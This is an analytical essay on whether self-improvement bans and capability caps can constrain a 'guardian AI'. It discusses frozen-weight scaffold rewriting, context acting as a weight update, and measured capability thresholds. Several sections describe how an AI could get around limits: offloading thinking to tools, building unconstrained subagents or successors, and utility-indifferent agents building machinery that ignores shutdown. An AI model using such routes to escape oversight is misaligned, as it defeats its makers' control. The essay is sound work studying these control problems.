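The argument assumes that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge what the system can reach while W stays fixed, and that W sets a ceiling, written V\*(W), on the quality that any scaffold the model can build will achieve. According to the paper, nobody has measured whether either assumption holds. It proposes, but does not run, an experiment in which one frozen model gets four increasingly rich scaffolds, from no tools to the freedom to write tools and keep them. For each scaffold, researchers would count the tasks that the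 model solves in at least one of many attempts. If the count doesn't rise, the richer scaffolds are only helping the model find solutions that it could have found anyway.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close to this experiment. The system started with a simple programming agent that was built around a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive. That agent looked at logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposed a new feature and edited its own code to add it. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if its score had dropped, because a poor version might lead to a better one later.

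One run, which took about two weeks, raised the score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. A separate run on Polyglot, which has programming tasks in several languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agent scored higher, at 38.0 per cent, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the researchers used during the search, so part of the gain on those tasks probably came from selecting an agent that happened to suit them. But the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also did well on Polyglot, scoring 28.9 per cent, although it had not seen any Polyglot tasks during the search.

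The improved agents could view and edit particular lines instead of whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. The extra attempts used more computation, and the original agent might have solved some of the same tasks with more tries. The results therefore don't show whether rewriting C expanded what the model could do. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) cites work in which automatically rewriting a harness sometimes did no better than giving the model more computation.

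This distinction may not matter much to a guardian's makers at first. If they approved a system that solved 20 per cent of its cases and it now solves 50 per cent, it has become more capable in practice, whichever explanation is right. The distinction would matter when they tried to predict how far the system could improve.

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the rules for choosing which agent to modify next. Zhou went further and let a frozen model rewrite both its harness and its strategy for improving the harness, with only an outermost layer of code off limits. Progress scores on text-based games rose by 39.3 points in one environment and 15.0 in another. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) sets out a general design for systems that rewrite their harnesses while their weights stay fixed.

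### How context can act like a weight change

Even a guardian that keeps no notes and writes no tools has to read, and reading can affect its output in the same way as a change to its weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the transformer, the design behind most language models. In a transformer, an attention layer gathers information from the model's input text and passes a list of numbers to the next layer, which multiplies the list by a matrix of weights. In this derivation, W refers only to that matrix.

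Suppose the attention layer passes on *a* when the model reads a question alone, and *a* + *d* when it reads the question together with some notes. With the notes, the next layer computes W(*a* + *d*). Now define a second matrix:

U = (W*d*)*a*ᵀ / |*a*|²

Here *a*ᵀ is *a* written as a row, and |*a*|² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying *a*ᵀ by *a* gives |*a*|², which cancels the denominator, so U*a* = W*d*. It follows that

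(W + U)*a* = W*a* + W*d* = W(*a* + *d*).

The frozen layer with the notes gives exactly the same output as an altered layer without them.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and let *a* = (1, 2) and *d* = (1, 1). Without the notes, the layer's output is (5, 5). Adding the notes changes its input to (2, 3) and its output to (8, 9). The formula gives U the rows (0.6, 1.2) and (0.8, 1.6), so W + U has the rows (1.6, 3.2) and (3.8, 2.6). Multiplying this matrix by the original *a* gives 1.6 + 6.4 = 8 and 3.8 + 5.2 = 9, the same output as with the notes.

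The result holds only if the list *a* is not all zeros, since the formula divides by |*a*|². More importantly, U depends on *a*, which differs for each token, the small piece of text that a model processes at one time. If another token has *a* = (2, −1), the matrix U above adds nothing to its output, though the notes might well affect that output, so the token needs its own U. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to other token positions, but each position still gets its own update.

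Real transformers also carry information around their layers, so the formula needs another adjustment. Dherin and colleagues derived the adjusted formula and checked it on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression (fitting straight-line relationships). The two computations agreed to about one part in a million. The researchers could only approximate the context's effect when they tried to replace it with a single fixed change to the weights.

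U is a mathematical equivalent of what happens when a model reads some notes, though no computer calculates it. It would exist even if the notes were gibberish, so the algebra doesn't prove that a model learns anything useful from its context. The evidence for that comes from experiments like the one with the simulated bank. But suppose the makers would say that a guardian had learned something if an engineer replaced W with W + U and it started answering correctly. They would have to say the same when notes produced the same answers, and so accept that a guardian can learn without its weights changing.

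The notes still differ in practice, because they affect the model only while they are in its context. To keep the benefit, the guardian has to store the notes and reread them, which gives the makers a chance to intervene.

### Widening the ban to memory and scaffold

A defender of process bans could reply that the makers should freeze C too, by forbidding the guardian to keep notes, write tools or change its control code. That ban would have stopped the Darwin Gödel Machine at its first edit and kept the banking agents at their starting scores.

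But it could also make the guardian quite bad at its job. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a harness that discarded its private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol had access to a record of recent moves and some brief comments, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. It scored 13.3 per cent on the public games. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and had the system summarise long conversations, Sol scored 38.3 per cent and produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own later results with Astra support the same conclusion.

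A guardian without notes couldn't follow a plan that took longer than one session. It would also forget corrections, which is a serious drawback in a system that people are supposed to be able to correct. If its makers explained on Monday that it had misread one of its goals, they would have to explain again on Tuesday or write the correction into its prompt.

The makers would also have to decide how often to erase what the guardian has learned. Erasing after every action puts it in Sol's position. Erasing after every case is less damaging, but a case could last months, and the guardian could learn a great deal in that time. No schedule can eliminate learning from context, because the guardian has to read to investigate.

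The makers might instead allow notes and have people read them, but this could become difficult. In the Standard harness, Astra wrote some of its notes in a compressed notation it had invented for its games, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". A patient reader can decode that with the game on screen, but a guardian's notes about thousands of suspects and laboratories would be much harder to follow. The Provider Adapter harness scored higher but was harder for outsiders to inspect, because ARC Prize couldn't see any of the reasoning it preserved. Makers who insisted on readable memory might therefore have to accept a noticeably weaker guardian.

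To freeze the scaffold, the makers must distinguish ordinary reasoning from acquiring a new tool. Writing a test for a program is ordinary reasoning, but running the test works like acquiring a new tool, because it lets the agent check repairs that it couldn't check before. *Audit the Scaffold* acknowledges having no principled way to draw this line. The makers could set a clear rule by forbidding the guardian to run any code it has written, but that would take away one of the most useful things current agents do.

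A less drastic option is to allow small changes under supervision. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a fixed model proposes limited edits to listed parts of its own harness, and the system keeps an edit only if test results support it. Each change is recorded and reversible, which would help an inspector see how a guardian had changed and undo a bad edit. But it wouldn't keep the guardian's capability constant. Scores rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, because the procedure selects edits that improve performance.

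### Whether the gains level off

A fair amount of evidence suggests that frozen-weight improvement often runs out quickly, which would make it less of a concern. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews systems that try to improve themselves and finds that most level off quickly. One method it discusses, Self-Refine, has a model criticise and revise its own work, but this stops helping after a few rounds. Without reliable outside feedback, models often fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse.

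*Audit the Scaffold* found a similar pattern. As agents based on Claude Sonnet revised their code over successive rounds, the average gain in their best score so far (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029. But the average included tasks the agents had already solved, where no further gain was possible, and the unsolved tasks were harder. Human programmers before AI tools also changed less code as a session went on. The slowdown therefore doesn't show that the agents were reaching a limit set by their weights.

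Some of the levelling off comes from the scale itself. If a score can't exceed 1 and an agent starts at 0.2, its total gains can't exceed 0.8, so if it keeps improving forever, the gains have to shrink towards zero. The same is true of an agent that retrains itself every night. A guardian with a nearly perfect score on an easy test could still be improving rapidly at something harder.

Tasks that a model can barely do provide better evidence that the weights set a limit. In Zhou's experiments, rewriting the harness improved performance on easier games but not on NLE, an environment based on the difficult game NetHack. Zhou attributes this to weak feedback and the model's limits. *SIA* also turns to weight updates after changes to the harness have converged.

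The limit may be far above a system's current performance, however. After running the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang, Hu and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both the original agent and the best evolved one. It scored 19.0 per cent in the original agent, about the same as the older model had, and 59.5 per cent in the evolved one. Anyone who had tested the newer model only in the original agent would have badly underestimated it. The researchers say that the underlying model limits their system, but they leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

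In another version of the system, the original agent made all the modifications and never improved at making them. This version's gains tapered off quickly, while the full system kept progressing. How soon a system levels off can therefore depend on whether the part that makes the improvements can itself change, so a ban could reasonably restrict that part more strictly.

Locking the weights is still useful. If the second assumption in *Audit the Scaffold* is right, locking them keeps the guardian below V\*(W), provided the scaffold can't write to the weights or bring in another model. But the makers would want a limit close to the ability they had approved, and V\*(W) is the best result from any scaffold the guardian could build, which nobody knows how to calculate in advance.

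## Tools, successors and outside help

The makers of a guardian AI can't forbid every improvement in the world, so a ban on self-improvement has to specify which ones count as the guardian improving itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this isn't obvious. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei doesn't exist in the game, so he never has to think about altering himself. Emmy is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her, so she can alter herself much as she would alter a chair. A guardian AI is in Emmy's position because its chips, notes and engineers all belong to one physical world, and its makers have to decide which of them count as the guardian.

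The table compares three possible boundaries.

| Boundary | What the ban covers | What it lets through | What it wrongly forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights file | Any change to the stored numbers | Notes, tools, new control code, a second AI | Rounding the numbers to save memory |
| The running system with its tools | Any change to the model, scaffold, memory or programs it uses | A separate AI on other computers, advice to engineers | Updating a map or patching a web browser |
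| Everything the system causes | Any improvement that depended on something the guardian did | Improvements that people make entirely on their own | Reporting its own mistakes |

A ban that covers the whole running system catches much more than one that covers only the weights, but it is hard to say where the system ends. Suppose the guardian uses a search engine that another company runs, and the company improves it overnight. If the search engine counts as part of the guardian, the company has put the guardian in breach of its ban. If it doesn't count, the guardian could escape the ban by having a friendly company run its tools.

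Copies cause a similar problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent with an identical copy might think it controls both or only one, depending on how it draws the boundary around itself. If one copy of a guardian retrains another, an inspector will find self-modification only when treating the two as a single system.

Counting everything the system causes would close these gaps, but it would also cover too much. If the guardian cures an engineer's illness and she later designs a better guardian, the cure would count as contributing to the improvement. The makers could count only the effects the guardian intended, but then an inspector would have to find out what it intended.

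### The calculator argument

People can't rewrite their brains, but they have found other ways to change how they think. Yudkowsky uses this as an argument in the Arbital entry on AI systems that use known algorithms and don't improve themselves. Most of us are slower and less reliable at long division than we'd like, so people built calculators and began doing arithmetic differently. An AI that can't modify itself but would prefer to think differently might do something similar with whatever it finds around it.

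For example, suppose a guardian is bad at estimating probabilities and its makers have locked its weights. It could write a statistics program on an ordinary computer and use it for every estimate. Over the years it might hand more of its work to such programs, until the locked model did little except pass questions along. An inspector would still find the original weights, even though the programs would be producing most of the answers.

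Whether a calculator counts as part of the person using it depends on why someone is asking. A teacher who wants to know if a pupil understands division takes the calculator away, while an employer who wants correct invoices lets the bookkeeper use one. The guardian's makers are more like the employer, because they will be affected by both the guardian and everything it has built. This is a fairly good reason to draw the guardian's boundary wider than its weights.

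The argument shows that an AI could get around the ban, but not how far it could get by doing so. A pocket calculator helps with little besides arithmetic, and people took centuries to get from counting boards to computers that help design other computers. An AI that writes a program in minutes might go faster. According to Yudkowsky, a lot depends on the gap between how the AI thinks and how it would prefer to think. If the gap is large, its makers might have to supervise it constantly to catch most of its attempts to get around the ban, and they could still miss some. He therefore recommends studying how an AI would want to change itself, even if the goal is only to build one that doesn't.

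### Christiano's objection

In the comments on the same Arbital entry, Paul Christiano explained why he doesn't distinguish self-modification from AI systems designing AI. People already do AI research with powerful computational tools, and he expects these tools to improve until human involvement no longer helps. Depending on the tools, these improvements could leave people with more or less control over the AI systems they produce.

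Christiano also doubts that avoiding self-modification changes the problem of control much. If the makers can control an AI that doesn't modify itself, he doesn't see why self-modification would make the task fundamentally different. If they can't control it and it starts designing new AI systems of its own accord, they have already lost, because it is doing things they don't want.

Christiano did describe one situation in which the distinction would matter. Suppose a careful project gets all its outside competitors to stop. Its own AI might then create competitors inside the project, and these might rapidly become powerful enough to threaten the project, or hide while they grew. He thought that this required an extreme view of how fast AI could take off. But a guardian AI, whose job is to stop outside competitors, would be in quite a similar situation, and the most dangerous remaining rival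 might be one it had built.

Yudkowsky replied that these were the scenarios that worried him. He cares about whether people still understand the algorithms, as he thinks they do after ordinary training. But if an AI invents a new kind of algorithm, existing methods of inspecting and controlling AI may not work on it. He expects no help with this from the AI that invented the algorithm.

Christiano doubted that AI would be no help with control work. He suggested that people can test improvements in AI by experiment, but may have to rely on human judgment to tell whether an AI is under control. This could make control work slower, but AI could still help with it. He also conceded that control gets harder when it has to keep up with many rounds of redesign, and that keeping the same designs for longer can make it easier in some respects. So even his view gives some support for a freeze.

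The two views suggest different wordings for a ban. If Christiano is right, the makers should drop the word "self" and forbid the guardian from designing AI of any kind, whether for itself, a successor or someone else. He wasn't recommending this; he thought agreements to hold back from more efficient AI were doomed unless the world became convinced the situation was extraordinarily dire. If Yudkowsky is right, the makers should forbid the guardian from using or building algorithms that people don't understand.

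A ban on AI design and a ban on poorly understood algorithms would often forbid different things. If the guardian trains a small network by a standard method, the ban on AI design forbids it, but the ban on poorly understood algorithms might allow it. If the guardian writes a 200,000-line scheduling program that no engineer can follow, the ban on poorly understood algorithms forbids it, but the ban on AI design covers it only if a scheduling program counts as AI. An advantage of both bans is that an inspector can apply them without deciding whether the new program is part of the guardian.

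### Parents and children

A successor is a separate AI system that the guardian builds, trains or helps to build. In an interview for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), DeepMind safety researcher Ramana Kumar says that one can view a self-improving agent as two agents, a parent and the child it turns into. The parent's total effects then include everything its descendants do. On this view, it makes little difference whether a guardian overwrites its own weights with better ones or runs the better ones on a second machine.

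Some people distinguish between an AI that improves itself and one that builds a better successor. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, a forum post, calls it "hard" self-improvement when a system changes its own design and keeps all its memories and goals. In the "easy" kind, AI researchers build a different and better AI, as when GPT-5 trains GPT-6. In the comments, keeping the old system's memories and goals is given as the difference between a new version of oneself and a successor. This difference could matter a great deal to someone worried about the guardian's goals, but it matters less for a capability cap, because either way a more capable system now exists.

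A ban that restricts only the original AI can leave any successor it builds unrestricted. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) presents a formal model in which each of the agent's actions has two parts, one that affects the environment and one that sets the agent's next policy, the rule by which it will choose its later actions. The agent leaves itself unmodified by choosing its current policy again. Allowing the agent only its original policy therefore bans self-modification in this model. But if the agent builds a second machine, that machine is part of the environment, and the ban doesn't affect it.

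The makers could instead let the guardian build only successors that it has verified will keep the cap. Kumar explains that this is difficult because a successor's reasoning may resemble or extend the guardian's, so the guardian would have to use its own reasoning to establish that the same kind of reasoning is sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no sufficiently strong and consistent proof system can prove its own consistency, which makes it hard for the guardian to show that what its successor has proved safe really is safe.

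Kumar's team tried a partial solution in a simulated setting called Botworld. It requires a proof that an action is safe for an arbitrary number of further steps, not for every possible future use. The team built much of the groundwork and got a better idea of what a full proof would take. (Whether a guardian would want a successor at all is a separate question. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI has reason to fear more capable systems, including an improved version of itself.)

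### Why a limit need not pass to the next system

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied a similar problem with a shutdown button in place of a cap. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it, and say it should create new agents only if those are corrigible too. One method they examined, utility indifference, adjusts the agent's score when someone presses the button, so that the agent has no incentive to prevent or cause a press.

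Let *N* be the score that the agent expects from an action if nobody presses the button, and let *S* be its score for how well everything shuts down if somebody does. If somebody presses the button, the agent expects *S* plus a correction *f* = *N* − *S*, which adds up to *N*, the same score it expects if nobody does.

Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a construction project. Suppose it is slightly easier to write software that ignores the button, so that *N* = 100. The machinery would keep running after a shutdown, which is terrible, so *S* = −1,000. Software that obeys the button takes a little more effort, so *N* = 99, but everything stops safely and *S* = 0. We can now work out what the agent expects if somebody presses the button:

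- If the software ignores the button, *f* = 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, and the total is −1,000 + 1,100 = 100.
- If the software obeys the button, *f* = 99 − 0 = 99, and the total is 0 + 99 = 99.

The agent also expects 100 and 99 if nobody presses the button, so it always prefers the software that ignores the button. Making *S* a thousand times worse wouldn't help, because *f* would grow by the same amount. The agent still shuts down when someone presses the button, but its machinery keeps running.

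A designer could penalise an agent for building other agents without shutdown buttons. Soares and colleagues think such penalties are generally unsatisfactory, because the agent still has a reason to search for something the penalty's definition doesn't cover. Telling the agent to pass on its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" could also go wrong, since it might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. Soares and colleagues found no solution. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a later attempt, aims for an agent that wants its child agents, and their children, to respond to the button.

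Current language models don't maximise an explicit score like this, so we can't use the example to predict what they would do. But it clearly shows how a limit can constrain an agent without constraining what it builds.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, thinks the same difficulty defeats many other limits. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, he considers an AI that must finish a task with a fixed amount of computing. It can use a little of that to create a subagent, a second agent with the same task and no limit. A ban on leaving a particular computer has the same weakness, because the AI can stay where it is while it plans an unconfined copy.

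*Appendix*, a post on how a subagent could get powerful, gives a small example in which a robot gets a reward for reaching a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Squares along the side permanently give any robot that steps on them the power to teleport. To stop the robot from gaining this power, its designers penalise it for any change in how quickly it could reach a red button that is accessible only by teleporting. The robot therefore zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporting square.

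But if the robot can build a second robot from materials nearby, it can avoid the long walk by building one and then doing nothing forever. The second robot steps on a teleporting square and goes straight to the blue button. This earns the reward because any robot on the button counts, and it avoids the penalty because the penalty measures only the first robot's power, which hasn't changed. The penalty already limits an ability rather than an operation, so the makers of a guardian wouldn't solve the problem just by switching from a process ban to a capability threshold.

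Even if every successor must carry the same limit as the original system, their combined resources can exceed it. If a guardian may use 1,000 chips and builds ten successors that may each use 1,000, together they can use 11,000 without any of them breaking its limit. The limit would have to apply to the guardian and its successors combined, and someone would have to decide which systems count as successors.

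Armstrong doubts that anyone can define a subagent well enough for this. He asks whether the term covers a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. The best definition he had found was a reactive intelligence that can plan, but an AI could build subagents that weren't "reactive" in the definition's sense.

*Tackling the subagent problem* tries to measure agency instead. An AI wants a paperclip that is behind one of 100 doors, and opening one door seals the rest. The AI will be asleep when someone announces the right door, so it programs a robot to fetch the paperclip. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time, while a robot that listens to the announcement succeeds every time. The gap roughly indicates how much information the robot itself processes. Armstrong thought this approach would probably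 fail on its own, and in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* he says he feels that the general problem of identifying subagents is unsolvable.

But a guardian's makers might not need a general definition. They could forbid the guardian from starting programs on unapproved machines, renting computers or hiring people. A system looking for a gap in these rules could find one, but the rules would still block the most obvious ways to build a successor.

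### Improvement across a laboratory

A guardian can also help produce a better guardian without building anything, by contributing to a loop in which people, AI agents and automated tests share the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes this kind of loop and gives AlphaEvolve as one example of AI assisting research. AlphaEvolve combined proposals from language models with search and automated evaluation to improve algorithms, including some used in infrastructure for AI development.

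This kind of help doesn't always set off a self-reinforcing process. The same paper separates three claims: that AI can assist research, that better AI makes the assistance more useful, and that the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. Evidence for the first doesn't establish the other two. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, of which programming takes three. An AI that does the programming in one month shortens the project by only a sixth, to ten months, because experiments and computing take as long as before.

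It is therefore hard to say when a laboratory has started to improve itself. A commenter on the forum post about recursive self-improvement mentions Claude Code, a programming tool that, some people say, writes most of its own code. The commenter considers this a partial loop and asks how little people must be involved before it fully counts as recursive self-improvement. To stop such a loop, the makers would have to restrict both what the AI does and what people and other programs may do with its output.

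### A guardian that gives advice

Suppose a guardian finds 60 of the 100 staged projects in its yearly drill. An engineer asks why it keeps missing the ones that rent small amounts of computing from many companies. The guardian replies that its training included very few such cases, and suggests adding 5,000 artificial ones and presenting them in a different order. The engineers agree, train a new guardian that way and put it in charge, and it finds 90 of the 100.

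If the ban covers only the weights file, nobody has broken it, because the old guardian's weights still match their fingerprint and the new guardian has a different file. The makers could extend the ban to whichever system currently holds the job, but that would forbid them from replacing a faulty guardian.

Drawing the boundary around the running system leads to the same conclusion. The old guardian has the same prompts, tools and notes as before, and its logs contain an answer to a question. The engineers asked for the advice and were free to reject it, which counts against any claim by an inspector that the guardian used them as tools. The Beijing red line also permits this, because people approved the improvement and did most of the work.

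If the ban covers everything the guardian causes, the advice breaks it. The guardian might also break the ban just by reporting that it had missed 40 projects, because the engineers could respond by collecting more examples. A guardian that strictly obeyed this rule would have to hide its failures from the people responsible for correcting it.

The makers could try to forbid only large contributions, as the rule against AIs playing a major role in improving AIs does. To measure the contribution, they would need to know how good the new guardian would have been without the advice. If they trained another guardian without the advice and it found 65 projects, the advice would account for 25 of the 30 extra projects. This test would require a second training run for every serious suggestion, and the makers would learn the answer only after building the better guardian.

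The guardian's makers could also forbid it to discuss AI design, but its job is to recognise dangerous AI projects and explain why they are dangerous. A report that a rival group would have succeeded with a different training method warns the makers about the group but also gives them research advice. Armstrong suggests restricting an AI to a fixed set of outputs, so the guardian might give only a project's location and a danger rating from one to five. Such a report would leave very little room for advice, but the makers would have to decide whether to raid a laboratory without knowing why the guardian had rated it a five.

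## Defining the cap by measured capability

With a capability threshold, the makers don't have to decide who deserves credit for an improvement. They test whichever guardian holds the job in the yearly drill. If it finds 90 of the 100 staged projects when the limit is 80, it is over the limit, even if engineers trained it on the old guardian's advice.

### Capability as a best score

To state a threshold precisely, the makers need a set of tasks, a scoring rule and a set *E* of permitted elicitations. An elicitation is anything testers do to bring out a system's full ability, such as better prompts, more tools, longer thinking time or further training. Let score(*s*, *e*) be the average score of system *s* when testers use elicitation *e*. The system's capability is its best score under any of them:

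C(*s*) = max score(*s*, *e*), over all *e* in *E*

The cap requires C(*s*) < *L*, where *L* is the limit.

The definition uses the best score because somebody, possibly the guardian, may later find a better way to use the system than the testers did. Suppose they try three elicitations and get scores of 45, 52 and 61. They now know that C(*s*) is at least 61. If the limit is 60, they have proved a breach. If it is 70, they have learned only that nothing they tried broke it. A good test can therefore show that a guardian is over its limit, but it can't show that the guardian is under it unless the testers have tried everything in *E*. (This assumes that the guardian isn't deliberately performing badly.)

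The strongest argument for a threshold is that it applies however the system got its score. A process ban needed a separate clause for each of the six ways to improve with frozen weights, and it would need another for each new method. A threshold covers retraining, notes, rewritten scaffolds, new tools and methods not yet invented, because all that matters is whether they raise C(*s*). It also permits harmless changes, so the guardian could round its weights to save memory or repair its own security holes without asking anyone.

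The makers still have to decide what *s* includes. Armstrong's robot kept its own power constant and let a second robot do the teleporting, and a test of the guardian alone would miss the same kind of workaround. The safest choice is probably to test the guardian together with everything it can direct, including other AI systems.

### Choosing the tasks, the set-up and the margin

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) defines a system's capability as an aggregate of its scores on many tasks, such as a weighted average, that never falls when a task score rises. This gives the makers one number to cap, but an average can stay the same while a dangerous ability improves. Suppose a guardian scores 60 at finding hidden projects, 60 at translation and 30 at breaking into computers, for an average of 50. If an update lowers its translation score to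 20 and raises its score for breaking into computers to 70, the average is still 50.

The makers could set a separate limit for each dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, so a low score in one area can't offset a high score in another. But someone has to list the dangerous abilities, which raises the same difficulty as listing forbidden operations. Some of the results people most want to prevent don't correspond to any test. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the US congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". That outcome-based limit is arguably the right one, but an inspector would need a measurable ability as a proxy for it.

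Measured capability depends on the set-up as much as on the tasks. OpenAI defines its highest cyber threshold for a "tool-augmented model", and one version of its highest biological threshold counts what a model can do when connected to tools and equipment. A guardian's makers would have to test it with its surveillance feeds and robots, or close substitutes. With a limit of 40 per cent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be under the limit in the original Darwin Gödel Machine agent (19.0) and over it in the evolved one (59.5), so the verdict depends on whether *E* includes the evolved agent. If *E* also includes further training, C(*s*) covers skills the guardian lacks but would gain from a few weeks of training, and many large models might then be over the limit.

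Whoever sets the cap must also choose how often a system has to succeed at a task to count as capable of it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives models tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It then fits a curve to the success rates to estimate a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given probability. On METR's original suite of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. With the same test results, Opus 4.5 would have exceeded a one-hour cap set at the 50 per cent level but not one set at 80 per cent.

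For dangerous abilities, the lower success rate is the better choice, because an intruder that succeeds half the time and can try five times has a 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent, chance of getting in at least once, if the attempts are independent. But the makers also need the guardian to be useful at a high success rate while staying harmless at a low one, so a wide gap between the two horizons works against them. Extending a logistic curve through the two figures for Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about 200 hours at 10 per cent success. This is pure extrapolation, but it suggests that a guardian reliable enough for half-hour jobs could occasionally manage very long ones.

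Finally, the makers need a margin below the level they consider dangerous. Suppose they set the danger level at 80 on the drill. With 100 cases, chance gives a standard deviation of up to 5 points, so they allow 10. They allow another 10 for better elicitation that somebody might find later, and 5 for what the guardian may learn before next year's drill. The highest score they can accept is 80 − 25 = 55. The guardian in the earlier examples found 60 projects in its first year, so it would fail before starting work. If the makers allowed 40 points for better elicitation, about the size of the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the highest score they could accept would be 25.

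### Capping growth instead of level

The margin includes an allowance for learning between tests, so even a cap on the level of capability depends on how fast capability can rise. The makers could cap that rate directly, as Goertzel does with the word "rapidly". They could also cap the feedback, meaning how strongly each gain in capability helps produce the next.

Jafari and colleagues give a condition for runaway growth, by which they mean that capability would become infinite in a finite time. Let *I* be capability, and suppose it grows at a rate of at least *cI*ᵖ, where *c* is a positive constant. If *p* is greater than 1, growth runs away no later than

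*T* = *I*(0)¹⁻ᵖ / (*c*(*p* − 1)).

If the rate is at most *cI*ᵖ and *p* is 1 or less, capability may keep rising forever but can't run away.

For example, suppose capability starts at 1 and *c* is 0.1 per year. All three systems in the table below then grow at 10 per cent a year at first. For *p* = 2, the formula gives *T* = 1 / (0.1 × 1) = 10 years.

| Year | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
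| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |

An inspector who measured only the growth rate in the first year couldn't tell these systems apart. No real system would reach infinity, since it would run out of electricity or useful problems first. But a cap on *p* would pick out the third system nine years before its growth became dramatic.

Ruling out runaway growth doesn't keep capability below a given level, though. The system with *p* = 1 reaches 100 after about 46 years, well within the guardian's 200 years. A hardware allotment doesn't necessarily prevent runaway growth either. In the model that Jafari and colleagues use, limits on power and bandwidth prevent it only if the gains from a fixed amount of computing grow roughly in proportion to capability, or more slowly. If better algorithms make the gains grow faster than that, *p* can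 exceed 1 on the same chips.

Jafari and colleagues propose estimating *p* from logged data, as the percentage change in growth associated with a 1 per cent change in capability. This estimate depends on where the capability scale starts. Suppose the system with *p* = 1 has a score of 10, and 10 is then added to every score, which changes nothing about the system. A 1 per cent rise in the new score, from 20 to 20.2, is a 2 per cent rise in the old one, so growth also rises by 2 per cent and the estimate becomes *p* = 2. The paper lists the choice of capability metric among its limitations, but this limitation is serious for an inspector who has to apply the test.

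### The strength of the feedback

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares how much each improvement helps research with how much harder it leaves the next one. The comparison gives a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χ*a* / σ

Here *a* measures how strongly extra capability raises the productivity of AI research, and χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and training to reach a successor. The denominator, σ, measures how quickly progress gets harder. Small gains lead to larger ones over successive development cycles when R is above 1, and fade when it is below 1.

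In one of Burtsev's scenarios, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current research methods, and *a* = 3. A gain of 0.01 would then raise research productivity by 3 per cent if all of the benefit got through. At the start χ is 0.5, so only 1.5 per cent does. The same gain also makes further research 2 per cent less productive, because σ is 2, so R is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. When capability reaches 0.2, more of the benefit gets through (2.64 per cent) and the loss is 2.5 per cent, so R is about 1.06. After that the easy discoveries run out, and R falls to 1 at a capability of about 0.3 and to 0.75 at 0.5, where Burtsev places human-level general AI for illustration.

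If this scale is the logarithm of the one in the table, and gains feed back without delay, the two conditions are equivalent, because *p* − 1 equals χ*a* − σ. The scenario starts with χ*a* − σ = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so *p* = 0.5, and *p* passes 1 exactly when R does.

A cap on feedback doesn't limit the level of capability, because R has the same value at capability 0 and at 0.5. It doesn't limit speed either. In this scenario capability takes 12.9 years to reach 0.5, and by the model's equations it rises at close to 0.04 a year the whole time, so an inspector watching the growth rate wouldn't notice when R crossed 1. Growth can also speed up without any change in R. With no feedback, the model takes 24 years to reach human-level AI and 96 to reach superintelligence. Ten times the research effort would cut these to 2.4 and 9.6 years while R stayed at zero.

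Something similar may already have happened at OpenAI, whose models improved unusually fast in 2026 at predicting held-out data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. If he is right, a cap on feedback would have allowed most of the acceleration.

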